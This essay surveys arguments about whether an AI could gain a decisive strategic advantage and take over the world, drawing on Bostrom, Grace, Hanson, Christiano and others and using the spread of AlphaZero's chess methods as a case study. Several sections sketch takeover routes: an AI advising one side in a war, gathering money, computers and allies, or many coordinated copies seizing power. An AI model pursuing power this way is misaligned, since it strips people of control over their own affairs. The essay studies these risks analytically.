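AI systems could also become much better at AI research without improving as much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help with such research "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". The feedback requires only narrow abilities. A laboratory's systems might rapidly get better at writing efficient code and running experiments, while a lack of data held back their ability to manage a factory or negotiate a contract. Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress, for example if faster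 research produced systems that needed less data to learn new tasks.

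## Could one improving system overpower the rest of the world?

Even if a system improved itself far beyond human ability, it would also need several other things to rule the world, including a lead that nobody could close, the resources to use that lead, and people or machines to carry out its plans. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. People still had to build the factories and separate the uranium, however good the plans were.

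Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, thinks people owe their power mostly to society and much less to individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to centuries of shared discoveries and a global system of trade. By the same reasoning, an AI somewhat more intelligent than any person would not automatically have better technology than everyone else. How much of the existing technology it could use would depend on whether people paid it, trusted it and let it own property.

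Grace still expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at working together. But an AI that set out to rule the world would have to beat a whole society, which is much harder than beating its most intelligent member.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a single project might overpower the rest of the world. Its system first reaches the "human baseline", the ability of a typical adult with the information and tools available in a developed country. At the "crossover", the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than the people working on it do. Later it reaches the "civilization baseline", where it equals the combined intellectual ability of humanity. Bostrom thought this rise would probably take between minutes and years, not decades.

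A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other advantages are enough for complete world domination. It may then create a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem. The term describes how much power this body has, so a singleton might use its power only to prevent disasters.

Whether the first project gains such an advantage depends partly on how far behind the second one is. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, summarizes his comparison with past technological races, in some of which the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. If the rise took only days, the leader could finish before anyone else began. A slower rise might also give the leader the advantage if it accelerated. In the earlier growth model with k = 2, a project that starts a year after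 the leader has an ability of 5 when the leader has 10, and only about 9 when the leader has 100.

The leader might not need large forces of its own. Readers of Grace's guide debated the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Some objected that the Spaniards also brought diseases and recruited many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, replied that an AI could have allies too. It might advise one side in a world war between human factions and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

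A program without an army could plausibly get the use of one that way. But this doesn't explain how the program would get so far ahead, which is the part Hanson disputes.

### Hanson's case against a local explosion

A local explosion is an intelligence explosion in which one system or team outgrows the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the usual version. A small team with a tiny share of the world's resources discovers a powerful new design for its AI. Within days to months, the AI becomes better than everybody else combined at some mixture of innovation and theft, and takes over. Hanson thought this sounded like a comic-book plot about a supervillain.

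On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asked what would let one project innovate faster than a world already trying as hard as it can. Better software may make it easier to write more software, but that helps programmers everywhere. Secrecy may also help less than expected. Suppose a project does 1% of the world's AI research, hides its own results and reads everyone else's. It benefits from 100% of the research and its rivals from 99%, so its advantage is tiny. If it can't use other people's results, it has to get 99 times as much from each unit of effort as they do just to keep up. Hiding its work also costs the project revenue it could have spent on growth.

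In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small improvements and that large ones are rare. A single invention can transform one product, such as a washing machine, and a firm may do well by keeping it secret. But a nation's economy includes so many products that no single invention matters much, and a nation that stopped exchanging ideas with others would hurt itself badly. Hanson thought a general AI close to human level would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a firm's. He therefore saw nothing unusual in a small team's sudden success at Go, and he said much the same about AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

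Even game programs tend to improve in small steps. One of Hanson's readers gave the example of Arimaa, a board game at which a program had recently beaten the human champion. The program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35 each, and many smaller ones made up the rest.

Hanson compared believers in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. Although industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, this person might imagine a single blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make everyone in town submit to him.

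Another reader replied that big changes often come from reorganising what already exists. Malcolm McLean's idea of moving goods in standard containers transformed world trade using existing ships and ports. This is a good objection to the claim that progress always requires many new parts. But containers transformed trade because everyone adopted them, and they did not give McLean control of the world's ports.

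Hanson's evidence is uneven. The passage Muehlhauser quotes lists 15 reasons for doubt in one paragraph, and Muehlhauser agreed with a commenter that the works Hanson cites are much weaker than his assertions. Hanson also expected broad ability to require thousands of good modules, with no single place to improve them all. The simple design of language models is evidence against this, and he was wrong about much of how general AI would work. But he was right that its methods would spread. Most developers adopted the same simple design, so it did not put one of them far ahead of everyone else.

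### How large a lead would be enough?

In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a small project with a budget of $1 billion would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then be equivalent to a $10 trillion economy, which is still only a modest fraction of world output. If it became only 1,000 times as productive, it would remain smaller than the world's militaries.

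One reader objected that the project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could steal from others or take control of their armies. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize the assets of an economically dominant firm. He worried more about a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research quickly grew from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

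A 10,000-fold increase takes a little over 13 doublings, so the value of a lead depends on how fast everyone is growing. Suppose all projects grow at the same rate and the leader is six months ahead:

| Time for ability to double | Leader's ability compared with its rivals' |
|---|---|
| 15 years (Hanson's figure for the world economy) | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | About 8,000 times |

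A fairly gradual rise could therefore still be enough, as Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He disputes the view that AI will spread through trade and theft, as industrial technology did, and that rivals only slightly behind will form coalitions against the leader. A coalition could easily overcome a 1.4-fold advantage, but probably not an 8,000-fold one.

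Domination is easier to imagine if the leader is a country. *The free world must prevail*, an essay from Situational Awareness on competition between democracies and China, claims that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. A country that starts with a quarter of the world's output needs only to triple it to match everyone else combined. But the government would hold the resulting power unless its AI took it from them.

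### How AlphaZero's method spread

Computer chess is a small test case for how long a lead lasts. Five weeks after DeepMind described AlphaZero in a preprint, volunteers announced Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project to reproduce it. The table shows Leela's results in the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading tournament for chess programs that ends with a 100-game "superfinal".

| Date | What happened | Result or strength |
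|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | DeepMind publishes its first AlphaZero paper | AlphaZero beats Stockfish |
| April 2018 | Leela enters the championship's lowest division | 1 win, 2 draws and 25 losses |
| Early 2019 | Leela reaches the superfinal | Loses to Stockfish, 49.5–50.5 |
| May 2019 | Leela wins the superfinal | Beats Stockfish, 53.5–46.5 |
| August 2020 | Stockfish's developers add a neural network | A gain of about 90 Elo points |
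| 2021 | Stockfish 14 learns from Leela's evaluations | At least 400 points above Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016 |

Leela's supporters donated computing time to play its training games. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) reports that the program passed AlphaZero's published chess strength in 2020.

Stockfish's neural network came from outside the project. Shogi programmers had introduced this kind of evaluation, and others adapted it for chess. Stockfish's announcement reported a gain of about 90 Elo points from the network. The developers released Stockfish 12 a month later, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported an estimated lead of 130 points over the previous version.

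The developers then trained Stockfish 14 on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated and billions more that Stockfish had. They called free access to both collections essential, and said that the engine had gained about 80 points a year over five years. At that rate, the 50-point lead in AlphaZero's published match equaled less than eight months of progress.

Secrecy slowed the volunteers but did not stop them. According to the Leela Chess Zero blog, DeepMind's original paper left out a crucial detail, the value of the constant c that sets how much the search explores. The volunteers decided their first value was too low and tried a much higher one, which never really worked. DeepMind published more details in December 2018.

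Copying a finished program is much faster than recreating one. The Stockfish team said in its announcement of version 13 that the company ChessBase was selling a slightly modified copy of a very recent Stockfish as Fat Fritz 2. A laboratory could lose its lead just as quickly if someone stole the files containing its best model.

A secret project that compares its AI only with earlier versions may also misjudge how far ahead it is. One series of Leela's networks reached a rating of more than 11,000 in games against other versions of itself, when a realistic figure was 3,400 to 3,500.

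Chess is a favourable case for Hanson, though. DeepMind published its method, Leela and Stockfish are free for anyone to study, and nobody had a strong reason to stop the ideas spreading. None of these programs could use its lead to do research, either. A laboratory whose AI sped up its own research would have much more to gain from secrecy.

### Public rankings and hidden leads

Among general models, a company's lead on a public test can disappear quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games, OpenAI's Astra more than doubled the score that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached two months earlier. This is only one test, but it suggests both that a company can't rely on keeping its lead and that a large gap can open within two months.

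Public scores may also understate a laboratory's lead, because they cover only the models that companies choose to show. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in June. If both release their models in July, the public sees a tie, but the first company was ahead for five months and could have used its model for research during that time. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their systems already do part of their research.

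This makes public rankings poor evidence that no laboratory is far ahead. But holding back a model is not evidence that a laboratory is far ahead, since its rivals may be doing the same. Hanson's argument about revenue also implies that a company loses sales by keeping its best model to itself. By the calculation above, a hidden lead of a few months would be decisive only if ability doubled every few weeks.

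### People can use AI too

Even an AI far ahead of its rivals would have to overcome human resistance. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak and Edelman argue that chess gives a misleading picture of this contest. A person has to play AlphaZero alone, but people resisting a hostile AI could use every tool they have, including other AI systems.

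The essay calls a task short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with designing a bridge, writing a program or winning a game of chess. Leading a company for ten years and taking over the world are long-term tasks. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass today's human performance at many short-term tasks, including hacking, but people would have that short-term AI to help them. An AI with long-term goals could overpower them only if systems like it were far more useful than any others in several important fields, and Barak and Edelman doubt that they would be.

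Their main reason is that intelligence helps less as plans get longer. A complex weather model beats simple rules for the next few days but has little advantage much further ahead. They expect business and politics to become unpredictable in a similar way.

Barak and Edelman also cite the test scores of Swedish men. The average doctor scored higher than roughly 88% of men, and the average head of a large company higher than only about 80%. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. But these scores compare people with other people, so they are weak evidence about an AI far outside the human range.

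Long-term strategy is also hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a program completes a 100-step plan about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. With the longer plan, it would rarely get a reward to learn from. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try a different move, but a program that bankrupts a company can't go back and try a different decision.

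Barak and Edelman also doubt that people would hand over control willingly. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen for reasons that only a huge tree of variations could explain. A company's board with an AI chief executive would likewise have to trust decisions it couldn't understand. Barak and Edelman think the board would prefer an AI adviser that explains how each proposal would help and leaves the decisions to people.

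The history of chess raises a problem for this argument. As Barak and Edelman acknowledge, teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the people would add nothing. If people also came to add nothing to an AI system's strategy, they could keep up only by letting their own AI systems decide.

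A long-term goal may not require long-term predictions, either. Stockfish wins without seeing to the end of the game, by choosing moves that lead to promising positions. An AI with the goal of gaining power could likewise collect money, computers and allies, and change its plans whenever something unexpected happened. One reader of the essay added that the AI needs only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Another reader questioned whether science is short-term work, because Richard Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

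Grace thinks people with good tools might do almost as well as an AI on important one-off tasks, where the time it takes to operate the tool hardly matters. The AI would have a larger advantage when events move fast. Some tasks can be done perfectly, so greater ability gives no further advantage. Haque and colleagues found that Leela made no mistakes in chess endings with only three pieces when it ran 400 simulations a move. Nobody knows how much better than people an AI could be at war or politics.

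Barak and Edelman's most practical suggestion is to use short-term AI to prove that important software is secure. This would also help against human attackers, but it wouldn't stop an AI that people had already given access to.

### Many copies of a human-level system

Some arguments about AI risk don't involve a chess program or a sudden intelligence explosion. Some of these don't require the AI to have a decisive advantage over the rest of the world either, since it could launch an attack that destroyed both civilisation and itself.

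One of these arguments starts with general systems about as capable as skilled people. Once a company has trained such a system, it can run many copies, and Chan and colleagues estimate that there could perhaps be millions. The copies could share what they learned and divide up a plan, so none of them would have to be a superhuman strategist. Together they might run businesses, break into computers and win people over, which would give them resources that a single clever program lacks.

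But the copies might not work together. Grace notes that AI systems could be far more capable in total than humanity and still not act together, because different people would control them. When two copies of Stockfish play each other, each tries to win, even though their code is identical. If each copy of Omohundro's rational chess robot valued only its own wins, the copies would compete for the same computers. They would cooperate reliably only if each also valued the others' wins.

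Grace argued in 2022 that the outcome also depends on how much of AI systems' thinking is aimed at taking power. Suppose AI does 10% of the world's intellectual work, systems with goals do a fifth of that, and those systems spend 5% of their effort on seizing power for themselves. Then 0.1% of the world's intellectual work would go toward AI systems seizing power for themselves. The real figures could be very different, and they might not rise gradually. If millions of copies of one model had the same hidden fault, they could all start to misbehave in the same circumstances, even if they had different owners.

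### Gradual loss of control

People could also lose control without any attack. If companies that let AI make their decisions do better than companies that don't, the others will follow, and governments may do the same. Each step makes sense to the people who take it, but eventually they may no longer understand the decisions well enough to reverse them.

AI progress could speed up without any machine rewriting its own code. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the writer J. Storrs Hall compared AI with aviation after the Wright brothers demonstrated their aeroplane in Paris. Once people saw that flying machines worked, money and talent poured in, which led to better aeroplanes and still more money.

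Doing valuable work does not necessarily give an AI power. Grace expects people to own most AI systems and collect the money those systems earn. The systems might do most of the work in the economy and still have no wages, property or vote. Employers would also have a reason to prefer people for jobs that require trust, because they can't easily check an AI's goals.

Grace adds that the usual argument for AI risk seems to apply equally well to corporations. They can do things far beyond any individual's ability, their goals differ from humanity's, and they seek power. Yet people have kept the resulting problems more or less under control.

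Corporations depend on human staff, who can refuse orders, resign or report a crime. Grace anticipates this reply, and says that the argument for AI risk then has to include this difference explicitly. It seems possible to do so, because a company that replaced its staff with AI would lose this check on its behaviour. Its owners might not be much of a check either, because an owner who can't judge the AI's decisions, and who would lose to competitors by overruling them, has the legal right to control the AI but little practical ability to do so.

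A slow loss of control would at least give people time to notice it. Grace imagines a case in which AI takes several decades to account for most of the world's thinking, and people get plenty of practice at dealing with its attempts to gain power. They would get much less if the change took only a few years.
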